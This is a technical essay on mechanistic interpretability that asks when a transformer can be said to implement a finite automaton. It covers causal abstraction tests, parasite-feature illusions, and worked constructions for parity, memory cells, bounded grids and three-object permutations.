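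The theorem assumes that there are countably many inputs, that different inputs give different activations at every layer, that some activations at every layer lead to each possible output, and that the algorithm's order of computation fits inside the network. Under the second assumption, each layer's activations determine the whole input, as Chalmers's record of inputs does, so a sufficiently complicated map can itself compute the algorithm's variable from them. The map can then select activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

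Such maps exist in practice too. Sutter and colleagues trained invertible networks to serve as the map and measured interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and breaks off before naming the person Kristi gives something to, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order of the names. Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

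Restricting the map in advance is one way, which can be combined with others, to avoid the implausible conclusion that random networks implement the algorithm. Linear maps did much worse on the random models, and their accuracy during training followed the model's own performance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the maps between two causal models are not unique, and uses linear maps of bounded size to define a network's representations. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) removes parts of the network and uses a fixed projection onto the remaining activations instead of learning a map.

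Geiger and colleagues instead keep the permissive definition of implementation, since even a contorted map gives a way to control the network, but deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works probably won't. Sutter and colleagues have some evidence for this. Accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences didn't occur in the sentences used to fit the map. They also report that their non-linear maps did generalise to unseen data from the same distribution, so a stricter test is needed. For an automaton, one could fit the state map on strings of up to 20 symbols and test it on strings of 40.

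Restricting the map to linear functions isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can pass the test by joining two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that controls the output.

Suppose a network chooses a singular verb when an internal number s is negative and a plural verb when it is positive. Suppose also that an unused neuron g is −1 when the subject is a man and +1 when it is a woman. Both subjects are singular, so s is −0.5 in either case. We can also describe the activations by the sum g + s and the difference g − s, which rotates the axes by 45° and rescales them. If we insert the sum from the woman's sentence, 0.5, into the man's sentence and keep his difference of −0.5, we get g = 0 and s = 0.5, so the verb becomes plural. An experimenter might conclude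 that the network uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although g has no effect on the verb.

*Parasite Features* reports the same effect in real models. In Pythia-1b, a small language model, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B is a more worrying case because the proposed variable, whether to carry a one, is plausible. A successful swap replaces the carry in 27 + 64 with "no carry" from 18 + 11, so the model answers 81 instead of 91. Plain rotations failed to do this, but maps of the type used in Pythia-1b succeeded.

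The researchers then deleted the two dimensions the map had found. Accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model evidently doesn't need those dimensions to add, or it can compensate when they are missing, as language models sometimes do. It may still represent the carry in some other way.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the use of idle directions matters. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which an intervention exploits a direction that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that this doesn't by itself make an intervention unfaithful. *Parasite Features* attributes the fault instead to linking two directions that are causally unrelated when the model runs normally. It concludes that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary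 but not sufficient for a faithful account, even with linear maps.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for an automaton account of a network. Let h(x) be the state that the state map assigns to the network's activations after the network has read the string x.

1. **Outputs:** the network and the automaton give the same output on every string within the claimed range.
2. **State map:** a single function h, chosen from a class that was fixed in advance, gives the automaton's state from specified activations, including on strings that played no part in fitting it.
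3. **Transitions:** h(xa) = δ(h(x), a) for every string x and symbol a in that range.
4. **Replacement:** replacing the activations for one state with those for another changes later outputs as δ predicts.
5. **Economy:** the automaton and the state map together are simpler than a table of answers.

An approximate account can pass the first four tests up to a measured error.

The output test narrows the choice of automaton but does not test the network's internal workings. Chalmers mentions that any two automata with the same input–output behaviour can be reduced to a common smaller one. The smallest such automaton is the natural candidate for the remaining tests, because extra states would not change the outputs.

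If h gives the correct state after every string, then it passes the transition test, h(xa) = δ(h(x), a), whether or not the network used the earlier state to compute the later one. The test becomes informative where the network makes mistakes. On the parity string 10110, the correct states are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Suppose the network's state after the third symbol is 1 by mistake. If the network computes each state from the previous one, the error should carry over and make the last two states 0 and 0. If it computes each state directly from the symbols, the last two will probably be correct.

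In the replacement test, an experimenter deliberately produces such an error, usually by activation patching. In the same example, they would replace the activations for state 0 after the third symbol with activations for state 1, then check whether 0 and 0 follow. Swapping activations between two different strings that end in the same state is also a useful test. This should change nothing, because an automaton treats all such strings alike.

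The result depends heavily on how many activations we replace. If we replace all of them at every layer for the whole string so far, everything that follows will be exactly as if the network had read a different string, so the test will only repeat the output test. If we replace just one vector at one layer, the change might not affect later positions, because they can still attend to the original symbols. An account should specify which activations contain the state, and a successful replacement is stronger evidence the fewer activations it involves.

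### The prefix tree

The economy test is needed because every function on strings of bounded length has an automaton that computes it. One such automaton, called a prefix tree, uses the strings themselves as states. The start state is the empty string, reading the symbol a in state x leads to state xa, and each state carries the output for its string. With the symbols 0 and 1 and strings of length at most two, the states are the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11.

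For two symbols and strings of up to 20 symbols, the number of states is

2^0 + 2^1 + … + 2^20 = 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151

If the two symbols stand for a five-cycle and a three-cycle that together generate all even permutations of five objects, an automaton with 60 states gives the same answers. Allowing inputs to be one symbol longer doubles the size of the tree, but the automaton still has 60 states.

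Without the economy test, the prefix tree would qualify as an explanation of almost any network. It matches the outputs by construction. A state map exists if different strings lead to different activations, although it may have to be complicated. The transitions hold because adding a symbol to a string always gives the next string. Replacement works if the experimenter may swap everything computed so far. The tree is the lookup table written as an automaton, and a length-bounded account can end up as nothing more than this table unless something limits the number of states.

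Few functions can be computed by a small automaton, so a network whose behaviour fits 60 states has a great deal of structure that an arbitrary function lacks. An automaton with 60,000 states and two symbols takes fewer than two million bits to write down, counting its transitions and a yes-or-no output for each state, so there are fewer than 2^2,000,000 such automata. There are 2^2,097,151 ways to label the strings in the tree with yes or no, so nearly all of those labellings need more than 60,000 states.

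The description length of an automaton explanation has to include the state map. The 60-state automaton has 120 transitions and takes about 700 bits, but a linear map from a vector of 512 numbers to 60 states has 30,720 coefficients, or about 490,000 bits at 16 bits each. A table of the final permutation for every string of up to ten symbols needs only about 12,000 bits. On this rough count, the automaton explanation is shorter than the table only when strings can be 16 or more symbols long. Counting the map also addresses the extreme cases that Sutter and colleagues describe. If the state map multiplies the permutations, most of the computation is in the map, and the small automaton explains little of what the network does.

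### At most one transition per layer

Transformers have a further constraint, regardless of the state map chosen. In a single forward pass, influence can reach a later position only by moving up at least one layer.

Consider a strict step-by-step reading of the automaton, on which the network computes every state q_t from the previous state q_{t−1} and the symbol σ_t. Let ℓ_t be the lowest layer at which position t contains q_t. Since q_t depends on a copy of q_{t−1} from a lower layer,

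ℓ_t ≥ ℓ_{t−1} + 1

and after T symbols ℓ_T ≥ ℓ_0 + T. No layer is higher than L, so T can be at most L, or L + 1 if the input vectors already contain the first state. When a 16-layer network reads 100 symbols, at least 80 or so of the transitions in the automaton's run can't correspond to steps in the network.

Mozer and colleagues describe this limit as the state running out of layers. Unlike the limit from complexity theory, it does not depend on an unproven conjecture, holds at any width and precision, and gives a definite number. It applies to parity and even to a gate that opens once and stays open. But it only rules out computing the states by updating them symbol by symbol. A transformer can instead determine whether the gate is open by checking for a coin anywhere in the string.

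The bound also limits what an unrestricted state map can do. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues requires the algorithm's order of computation to fit inside the network. They consider this likely for most reasonable algorithms, given the size of modern networks, but a chain of 100 dependent states doesn't fit into 16 layers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a 16-layer network can implement the automaton step by step on strings of that length. A map could still give the correct state at every position, and so pass the tests for a state map and for transitions.

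The layer where the state appears also affects the replacement test. If the correct state is present only in the top layer, replacing it can change only the output at that position, because no later position reads from the top layer. If it is present in a lower layer, a later position can read it in the next layer up, however many symbols lie between them. That position might combine the state with the effect of all those symbols in one step, and the final output would then change just as δ predicts, even though the network never computed the states in between. Telling these cases apart requires testing the replacement on the intermediate states as well as the last output.

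Mozer and colleagues discuss a model that reads about a man taking a fishing pole to "the bank". Its deeper layers interpret this as a river bank, but the shallow layers at later positions can't use that interpretation. If then asked whether the bank has an ATM, the model may answer as if it were a financial bank.

### Segments as variables

A defender of automaton explanations can reply that the variables could be the state-to-state maps for whole segments of the string, rather than the states themselves. An associative scan computes these maps, and causal abstraction can be applied to any algorithm with well-defined variables.

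The tests carry over, with the state map now a function from activations to segment maps and the transition test now a test of composition. For the replacement test, suppose we split the parity string 10110 into 10, 11 and 0, whose maps are flip, keep and keep. If we replace the middle segment's activations with ones that stand for "flip", the final state should change from 1 to 0. Here too, the experimenter should check that later layers use the segment's map rather than the symbols.

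An account in these terms still uses the automaton, because δ determines each segment map and how the maps combine. But it no longer includes the claim that the network passes through the automaton's states one after another. Mozer and colleagues similarly note that some chains of updates reduce to a single function of the starting state and all the inputs, which one layer may be able to compute.

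The drawback of the segment account is that there can be many more maps than states. An automaton with ten states can have as many as 10^10 maps, and three suitable symbols are enough to produce them all. A full list of those maps would be nearly twice as long as the prefix tree for strings of up to 20 symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, which has about 5.2 billion states. For such an automaton, the segment account is compact only if the maps can be described more simply than by listing them.

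## Parity: a network that counts

Parity has only two segment maps, keep and flip, so a scan would describe it compactly at any length. But transformers have a shorter way to compute it. The order of the symbols doesn't matter, so a network can count the 1s so far and check whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that one layer can do this for strings up to any chosen length, and their experiments suggest that trained transformers do something similar.

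### One layer on eight symbols

When attention spreads evenly over the symbols so far, its output is the fraction of them that are 1s. That fraction doesn't determine the parity. In the string 10110010, the fraction is one half after two, six and eight symbols, but the number of 1s at those points is 1, 3 and 4. The network also has to multiply the fraction by the number of symbols to recover the number of 1s.

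Liu and colleagues avoid the multiplication by putting a dummy symbol with value 0 in front of the string. For strings of up to T symbols, position t gives each real symbol a weight of 1 and the dummy a weight of 2T − t, before softmax scales the weights to sum to one. The total is 2T whatever t is, so the attention output is always the count divided by 2T. With T = 8, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
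|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraction of 1s | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 1/2 |
| Attention output | 1/16 | 1/16 | 2/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The feedforward network then converts the attention output into the parity using ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Four units can be combined to produce a bump, which is 1 near one chosen value and 0 near the other possible values. Adding the bumps at 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 gives the parity, because 1, 3, 5 and 7 are the odd counts. In effect, this is a lookup table with nine entries, one for each count from 0 to 8.

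The parity automaton has two states, but the variable inside this layer is a count with T + 1 possible values. The parity appears only at the end, and no other position uses it. Position 8 counts all eight symbols again instead of updating the parity from position 7.

The lookup table also has to grow with the string. Giving every count its own bump uses more units than necessary, since a single zigzag line through all the counts would do, and each ReLU unit can add one bend to it. But Zhu and Chiang (2026) point out in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* that every additional 1 must flip the output, and a fixed number of units can produce only a limited number of flips. For the one-layer networks they study, h hidden units are too few for strings of more than h + 1 symbols, so eight symbols need at least seven units and 10,000 need at least 9,999.

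A network that stepped through the two states would not have this problem. *ALTA* (2024) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, and includes both kinds of parity program. One adds up the 1s and takes the remainder after dividing by 2. The other combines each position's bit with the parity at the position to its left, and needs only seven hidden units. This second program runs on a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and the parity moves one position along the string in each round. Longer strings need more rounds but not a larger program.

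### One network for every length

Liu and colleagues construct a new, wider network for each maximum length. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that no single one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths, even with exact arithmetic.

Their proof uses sensitivity, which is the number of positions in a string where changing the symbol would change the output. For parity, changing any symbol changes the output, so a string of n symbols has sensitivity n. They show that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Majority, the task of deciding whether most symbols are 1s, comes close to this limit. Changing one symbol affects its output only if the numbers of 1s and 0s are nearly equal.

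*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives a two-layer construction for parity. The first layer finds the fraction of 1s, and the second tests whether position k is even or odd, where k is the number of 1s. The positions serve as a lookup table, which grows with the string without enlarging the network. The string 10110010 has four 1s, so the network would check position 4 and find that it is even, whatever symbol is there.

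This version needs position information that depends on the total length of the string, which language models don't normally have. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove that requirement and several others by using four layers. In the central step, attention still concentrates on position k and reads off +1 if k is even or −1 if it is odd. So even the constructions that work at every length compute a count and then look up its parity.

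### When two counts become one number

When numbers are stored with a fixed number of bits, rounding erases the difference of 1/T between neighbouring counts once T is large enough. How large T must be depends on the number format. Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, or about 0.004.

In a string of 100 symbols, neighbouring counts give fractions that differ by 0.01 and remain distinct after rounding. In a string of 1,000 symbols, 600 and 601 ones give fractions of 0.600 and 0.601, which both round to 154/256, so later parts of the network receive the same number for an even count and an odd one. About four neighbouring counts share each value in this range. Counts can start to merge once the string is longer than 256 symbols.

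Dividing by 2T instead of t doesn't help, because the gaps between counts shrink by the same proportion as the spacing between representable numbers. Strings with few 1s can be longer before neighbouring counts round to the same value, since the spacing halves whenever the fraction drops below another power of one half. Computing the sum inside attention at higher precision doesn't help either if the network then stores the result in bfloat16. With 32-bit numbers, the limit is about 16.8 million symbols. A network could also divide the string among several attention heads, each with a smaller count, so the limit of 256 applies to this construction but not to every transformer that uses bfloat16.

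### Rare counts and longer strings

Trained transformers start making mistakes long before that. On strings of 100 symbols, the best of 20 two-layer networks that Liu and colleagues trained on parity got 99.8% of the states right, but the median was 83.0%. With one layer, the median was 56.4%, not much better than guessing. These networks had 512 hidden units per layer, more than the 404 needed for 101 bumps of four units each. Training evidently doesn't find the one-layer solution reliably even when the network is wide enough for it.

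Liu and colleagues then looked for signs of counting. They trained transformers on strings of 40 symbols in which each symbol was a 1 with probability 0.5. They tested them on strings of the same length but varied the probability from 0.05 to 0.95. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from 0.5. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, had perfect accuracy at every probability tested.

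The training strings had about twenty 1s each. Fewer than one in a billion would have 38 or more, the average number when the probability of a 1 is 0.95. If the network relies on a table of counts, it has had no chance to learn the entry for 38. To check this, Liu and colleagues grouped the test strings by their number of 1s and found that accuracy was lower for counts far from 20.

The network did even worse on strings with few 1s than on strings with many. This was surprising because it had to give the parity after every symbol, so low counts came up constantly during training, near the beginning of each string. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate the count with the position. A count of 3 is normal after six symbols but almost never occurs after 40. When they shifted the position numbers by a random amount during training, accuracy on low counts improved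 greatly.

They also tested networks trained on 40-symbol strings at lengths from 8 to 128. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40 symbols, while the LSTM again made no mistakes. Random shifts again helped, as did removing position information, but neither made the transformers perfect. The drop in accuracy fits with counting, since a random string of 128 symbols has about sixty-four 1s, more than any training string could have.

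Larger and more recent transformers have the same difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 variable updates, including addition with wrap-around, which includes parity as a special case. On these tasks, the transformers failed to generalise beyond the training lengths, while Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, was still perfectly accurate at 64,000 updates.

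### Why parity is hard to learn

Hahn proved in 2020 that, under two simplified models of attention, no transformer can compute parity for every input length. Later constructions showed that more realistic transformers can, so the theorem doesn't explain why transformers are still hard to train on parity. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) suggest that training is hard because the weights have to be set so precisely.

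In a transformer without layer normalisation, changing one of n symbols changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n. To compute parity, the network must reverse its answer in response to that small difference. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can magnify the difference, but it also magnifies the effect of small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that for long enough strings, even tiny random changes to a parity network's weights will usually make it compute a much less sensitive function.

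Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols and adding a little random noise to the weights. For parity, the noise changed the outputs more as the strings got longer. For majority and two other less sensitive tasks, the effect was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Transformers trained on parity are therefore also unlikely to generalise to longer strings, because weights that are almost right for 30 symbols may not be close enough for 300. The theorem covers transformers in which every position sees the whole string. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether it extends to networks in which each position sees only earlier symbols, such as those of Liu and colleagues.

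Counting may not be the main difficulty. Majority also depends on the number of 1s, but its answer changes only once as that number grows, at the halfway point. Zhu and Chiang trained one-layer transformers on majority with strings of up to 51 symbols, and the transformers were still 82.6% accurate at ten times that length. Zhu and Chiang also calculated the share of weight settings within fixed bounds that solve a task exactly. For majority, this share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(n log n). For parity, it is zero once the string is too long for the number of hidden units.

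Other theoretical work is consistent with this but less conclusive. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, also analyse a network that averages the bits and then looks up the remainder. Their upper bound on the error for parity grows exponentially with the string length, but only linearly if the network writes out intermediate steps. An upper bound doesn't prove that a single pass must fail.

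According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), experiments have found only partial generalisation to longer strings, even where the network could express a fully general solution. The best predictor of this generalisation is whether a task can be written in C-RASP, a simple programming language that researchers use to model transformers. Of the finite automata, C-RASP can express only some aperiodic ones, which excludes parity.

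### Automaton or counter?

We could explain one of these transformers by saying that it implements the parity automaton, or that it counts the 1s and looks up the parity. Both explanations fit every string the network gets right, so we have to use its mistakes to decide between them.

| Change at test time | Expected for a parity automaton | Expected for a counter and lookup | Observed by Liu and colleagues |
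|---|---|---|---|
| Many more 1s, same length | no change | errors at rare counts | accuracy falls |
| Longer strings | no change | errors at new counts | accuracy falls |
| Far fewer 1s, same length | no change | no change | accuracy falls |

The counter does better, but the last row means it needs a correction. The network's table seems to depend on position as well as count. Restricting the automaton explanation to strings like those in training would make it accurate, but it wouldn't show where the network fails. A length bound alone isn't enough for the output test, because the network makes mistakes even on strings of the training length.

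The transition test could also separate the two explanations. An error in a stored parity would carry over to later positions, but a wrong table entry would affect only the positions with the corresponding count. If the entry for a count of 3 is wrong, the network's answers on 10110010 will be wrong at positions 4, 5 and 6 and right again at positions 7 and 8.

A linear map can read the parity state from the activations after the feedforward network, but not from those before it. In the earlier activations, odd and even counts alternate along a line, so no linear threshold separates them. A nonlinear map could separate them, but only by computing the count's remainder modulo 2 itself, which is the step we wanted to find in the network.

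In the one-layer construction, the automaton fails the replacement test completely because no later position uses the state. The counter passes a version of the test at a single position. Raising the attention output at position 8 from 4/16 to 5/16 should flip the answer, and raising it to 6/16 should leave the answer unchanged. For their trained networks, Liu and colleagues inferred the count from the pattern of errors. This is weaker evidence than they would get by changing the count directly.

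The counter is larger than a two-state automaton but far smaller than a table of answers. For strings of up to 40 symbols, it needs 41 entries if position doesn't matter, while the prefix tree has about 2.2 trillion states. One could also write the counter as a 41-state automaton in which each 1 moves the state up by one. This automaton would give the correct count at every position, but a one-layer network doesn't step through its states either.

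## Memory cells, a bounded grid and three-object permutations

Counting works for parity because symbol order doesn't matter, but in most automata it does, so a total over the whole string can't give the state. However, every solvable automaton splits into small parts, and a transformer can compute each part with either a total or a lookup.

### The Krohn–Rhodes cascade

The parts come from the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, which arranges them in a fixed order called a cascade. Each part is a small automaton, and all of them move at every step. The first reads the input symbol, and Liu and colleagues write the symbol that the i-th one reads as

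σ⁽ⁱ⁾ = φ⁽ⁱ⁾(q⁽¹⁾, …, q⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, σ)

where σ is the original input symbol, q⁽¹⁾ to q⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ are the states of the earlier automata, and φ⁽ⁱ⁾ is a fixed table that acts as the wiring. One more table translates the combined state of the whole cascade into a state of the original automaton.

A cascade needs only memory cells and simple groups, which are groups whose only normal subgroups are the whole group and the trivial one. For a solvable automaton, the simple groups are all counters that wrap round at a prime number.

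Later parts of a cascade never affect earlier ones, so a transformer can compute the first part's state at every position, use those states to find the second part's inputs at every position, and continue down the cascade. This is why the network depth in Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues doesn't depend on string length. For an automaton with n states, the cascade has at most n levels, with the parts on each level running in parallel, and the network needs at most 3n² log₂ n + 7n layers.

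The required width is much larger. There can be up to 2ⁿ parts with up to n states each, and the layers that store the wiring may need a hidden unit for every combination of states.

| States (n) | Layers, at most | Combinations of states, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 16 |
| 3 | 63 | 6,561 |
| 4 | 124 | about 4 billion |
| 6 | 321 | about 6 × 10⁴⁹ |

The width also has a term proportional to the length of the string, because each counter needs a lookup table like the one for parity. These are worst-case bounds that cover every solvable automaton. Parity, which has two states, needs only one layer, although the bound gives 26. The examples below need one to four layers.

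### A memory cell

The one-bit memory cell always holds the value of the most recent "set" symbol, so a transformer can find the cell's state by looking up that symbol.

Liu and colleagues do this with a single attention head. For strings of up to T symbols, a "set" symbol at position j gets the score c × j/T, and a "keep" symbol gets c × (j/T − 1), where c is a large constant. The scores of "set" symbols are all positive and rise with position, while no "keep" symbol scores above zero. With T = 8, position 8 gives the earlier positions and itself these scores:

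| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | set to 1 | keep | set to 0 | keep | set to 1 | keep | keep | keep |
| Score ÷ c | 1/8 | −6/8 | 3/8 | −4/8 | 5/8 | −2/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| State | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Position 5 has the highest score, so position 8 copies the 1 from there. If no "set" symbol has appeared yet, the head can only attend to "keep" symbols, and the construction gives those the starting state as their value.

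Softmax never puts all the weight on one position, so c must be large enough to make the other weights negligible. Two neighbouring "set" symbols differ in score by only c/T. In this example, Liu and colleagues' formula gives c ≈ 44, so every other position gets at most 1/256 of the weight on the last "set" symbol. The feedforward network then rounds the result to 0 or 1. A longer string needs a larger c, so even this simple lookup works only up to a maximum length.

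Within that length, the two-state automaton passes the output test, and a linear map can read the correct state at every position. The transition test adds nothing while every answer is correct, but the replacement test is more informative. If an experimenter changes the state computed at position 6, the answers at positions 7 and 8 stay the same, because those positions also read from position 5. If the experimenter changes the value stored at position 5 before attention reads it, the answers at positions 5 to 8 all change, as the automaton predicts. The automaton therefore passes at positions where a write takes place, but there the state is just a copy of the symbol. The automaton and its state map are small enough to meet the economy requirement, but an account that says the network carries the state forward is wrong, because the network looks the state up.

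### Sporadic errors in trained networks

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by much the same team, tested how reliably transformers learn this lookup. It used strings of alternating instructions and bits, such as "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", where the letters stand for write, ignore and read. The bit after a read must repeat the bit after the latest write. Each string had 256 instruction-bit pairs. In training, 10% of the instructions were writes, 10% reads and 80% ignores.

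They then tested the networks on two kinds of string that were rare in training. In the sparse strings, only 1% of instructions were writes, so a read often had to reach back a hundred pairs instead of about ten. In the dense strings, 45% were writes, so the right bit was usually very close, but there were many other written bits that the network could retrieve by mistake.

The transformers could seem perfect on new strings from the training distribution, but they made occasional read errors on both sparse and dense strings. The number of errors varied between random seeds and even during a single training run. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth as much training.

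Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to find ways to reduce these errors. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best, but only 6 of the 25 networks trained this way had no detected errors. Larger networks and longer training helped far less. Penalising spread-out attention reduced the errors by about a factor of ten. Some of the remaining errors came from attention focused sharply on the wrong write, such as the first one in the string.

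The results on dense strings rule out the explanation that the network uses only the last few symbols, since such a network would fail on sparse strings but do well on dense ones. The results fit better with attention that is so diffuse that it blends several bits, or that picks out the wrong write. Liu and colleagues trained a network with the penalty on a simpler version of the task and found one head whose attention matched the ideal lookup exactly. The patterns in an ordinary network were more complicated, and Liu and colleagues warn that learned solutions generally don't coincide with the natural theoretical construction. "Copy the last write" is therefore an approximate account of these transformers, and its error needs to be measured for each distribution of strings.

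The transformers trained for *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* had the same weakness at greater lengths. On tasks in which a program overwrites variables, they were accurate at the training lengths. Transformers without position information got worse immediately beyond those lengths, while those with rotary position embeddings stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length. Neither kind generalised perfectly, even when the program could write to each variable only once. Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly both with overwriting and without it.

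Frontier models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did well on both tasks in the same benchmark. On tasks with modular counters, their performance fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These are reasoning models that can write out intermediate steps, so their good results don't show that a single forward pass can do the lookup reliably.

### The bounded grid

In the grid automaton, a walker stands on a line of places numbered 0 to S. The symbol R moves the walker one place right and L moves it one place left, but a move into the wall at either end has no effect. The order of the moves can matter. From place 0, LLRR ends at place 2 but LRLR ends at place 1, because the wall blocks two moves in the first sequence and one in the second. From place 2 on a line of four places, both sequences end at place 2.

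If we know when the walker was last at a wall, we can find its position by adding up the moves since then, without following it step by step to see which earlier moves a wall blocked. The problem is to find that moment in parallel.

The solution in Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues uses a running total that ignores the walls and counts every R as +1 and every L as −1. Here is a run on four places, so S = 3, starting from place 0:

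| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | R | R | R | R | L | L | R | L |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| True place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

To find the walker's position after step 8, we go back until the totals include S + 1 = 4 different values. This takes us to step 1, with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. The highest total last occurred at step 4 and the lowest at step 1. The later of these two steps marks a wall, and because the total there is the highest, it is the right-hand wall, at position 3. The total has fallen by 2 since step 4, so the walker is at 3 − 2 = 1, which matches the table.

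The walker must be at the wall at step 4 because its place is never less than the rise in the total since step 1. The place starts at 0 or more, and the rise starts at 0. An R adds one to both, unless the walker is at the right-hand wall, where the place is already as high as the rise can get. An L subtracts one from both, unless the left-hand wall blocks the walker, in which case only the rise falls. At step 4 the rise is 3, so the walker is at place 3. The mirror-image argument covers the case where the lowest total comes later. If the string is too short to give four different totals, the construction adds L moves at the beginning, which leave the walker at place 0.

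A transformer can do this with two attention layers. The first layer uses uniform attention to compute the running totals, as in the parity network. The second has 2S + 1 heads (seven in the example). Each head searches for the last position where the total differed from the current one by a particular amount between −S and +S. A feedforward network then identifies the wall and computes the place. For larger grids, this feedforward network must also be larger, with either a width that grows exponentially with S or a depth that grows as log S.

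This isn't the grid automaton's Krohn–Rhodes cascade, which consists entirely of memory cells, with no totals, because the automaton is aperiodic. For nine places, that cascade could have nine levels, which would take 17 layers, nine for the levels and eight for the wiring between them.

Trained networks look more like the two-layer solution. In four-layer transformers that had learned the grid, Liu and colleagues found a first-layer head with nearly uniform attention. They also found last-layer heads, one for each wall, that concentrated on steps where the walker was at that wall and gave no weight to anything earlier. They mention on their project page that these patterns helped them find the exact algorithm, so the theory came after the trained networks. The accuracies also fit the two-layer solution. On nine places, the best one-layer network got 92.2% of the states right, and the best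 two-layer network got 100%.

Attention patterns alone are modest evidence, because a high weight doesn't show what information a head copies. A weight near zero is more useful, since it rules out a direct contribution from that position through that head. The near-zero weights on positions before each wall therefore support the account better than the high weights on the walls do.

On the five tests, the grid automaton does about as well as the memory cell. It gives the right outputs, a map can read the walker's place from the top of the network, and the automaton is very small, with nine states. But if the network works as in Theorem 3, replacing the place computed at step 7 won't affect step 8, which uses the running totals. Adding the same amount to every stored total should also change nothing, because only the differences between totals matter.

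The two accounts also predict different mistakes. In a random string of 100 moves, the running total rarely goes beyond 30 in either direction. In a string with 90 Rs and 10 Ls, it reaches about 80, although the walker spends nearly all its time beside the right-hand wall. A network that steps through places would handle such a string easily, but one that relies on running totals might fail, much as the parity networks failed on rare counts.

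### Three-object permutations in two stages

The permutations of three objects split into two counters, as the ring-and-direction automaton does. Three objects start in places 0, 1 and 2 in the order ABC. The symbol "rotate" moves every object one place to the right, with the last moving to the front, so ABC becomes CAB. The symbol "swap" exchanges the objects in places 1 and 2, so ABC becomes ACB.

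The first stage is the parity automaton again. It ignores the rotations and computes a direction b, which is +1 if the number of swaps so far is even and −1 if it is odd. The second stage keeps a total modulo 3, adding the current value of b at each rotation. The place of A is b times this total, modulo 3. The object in the next place after A, counting place 0 as next after place 2, is B if b is +1 and C if b is −1.

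Here are both stages on a word of six symbols:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | swap | rotate | rotate | swap | rotate | swap |
| Direction b | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Signed rotation | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Total modulo 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Place of A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Arrangement | ACB | BAC | CBA | CAB | BCA | BAC |

After the sixth symbol the direction is −1 and the total is 2. Their product is −2, which is 1 modulo 3, so A is in place 1. Since the direction is −1, C follows A and the arrangement is BAC. Readers can check the bottom row by moving the letters one symbol at a time, but the two stages never use that row.

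Each stage is a running total, so one layer of uniform attention can compute it for the whole string at once. Liu and colleagues' general construction uses four layers because it adds one to attach the signs and another to multiply by the direction at the end. The stages must stay in this order because a rotation's sign depends on the swaps before it.

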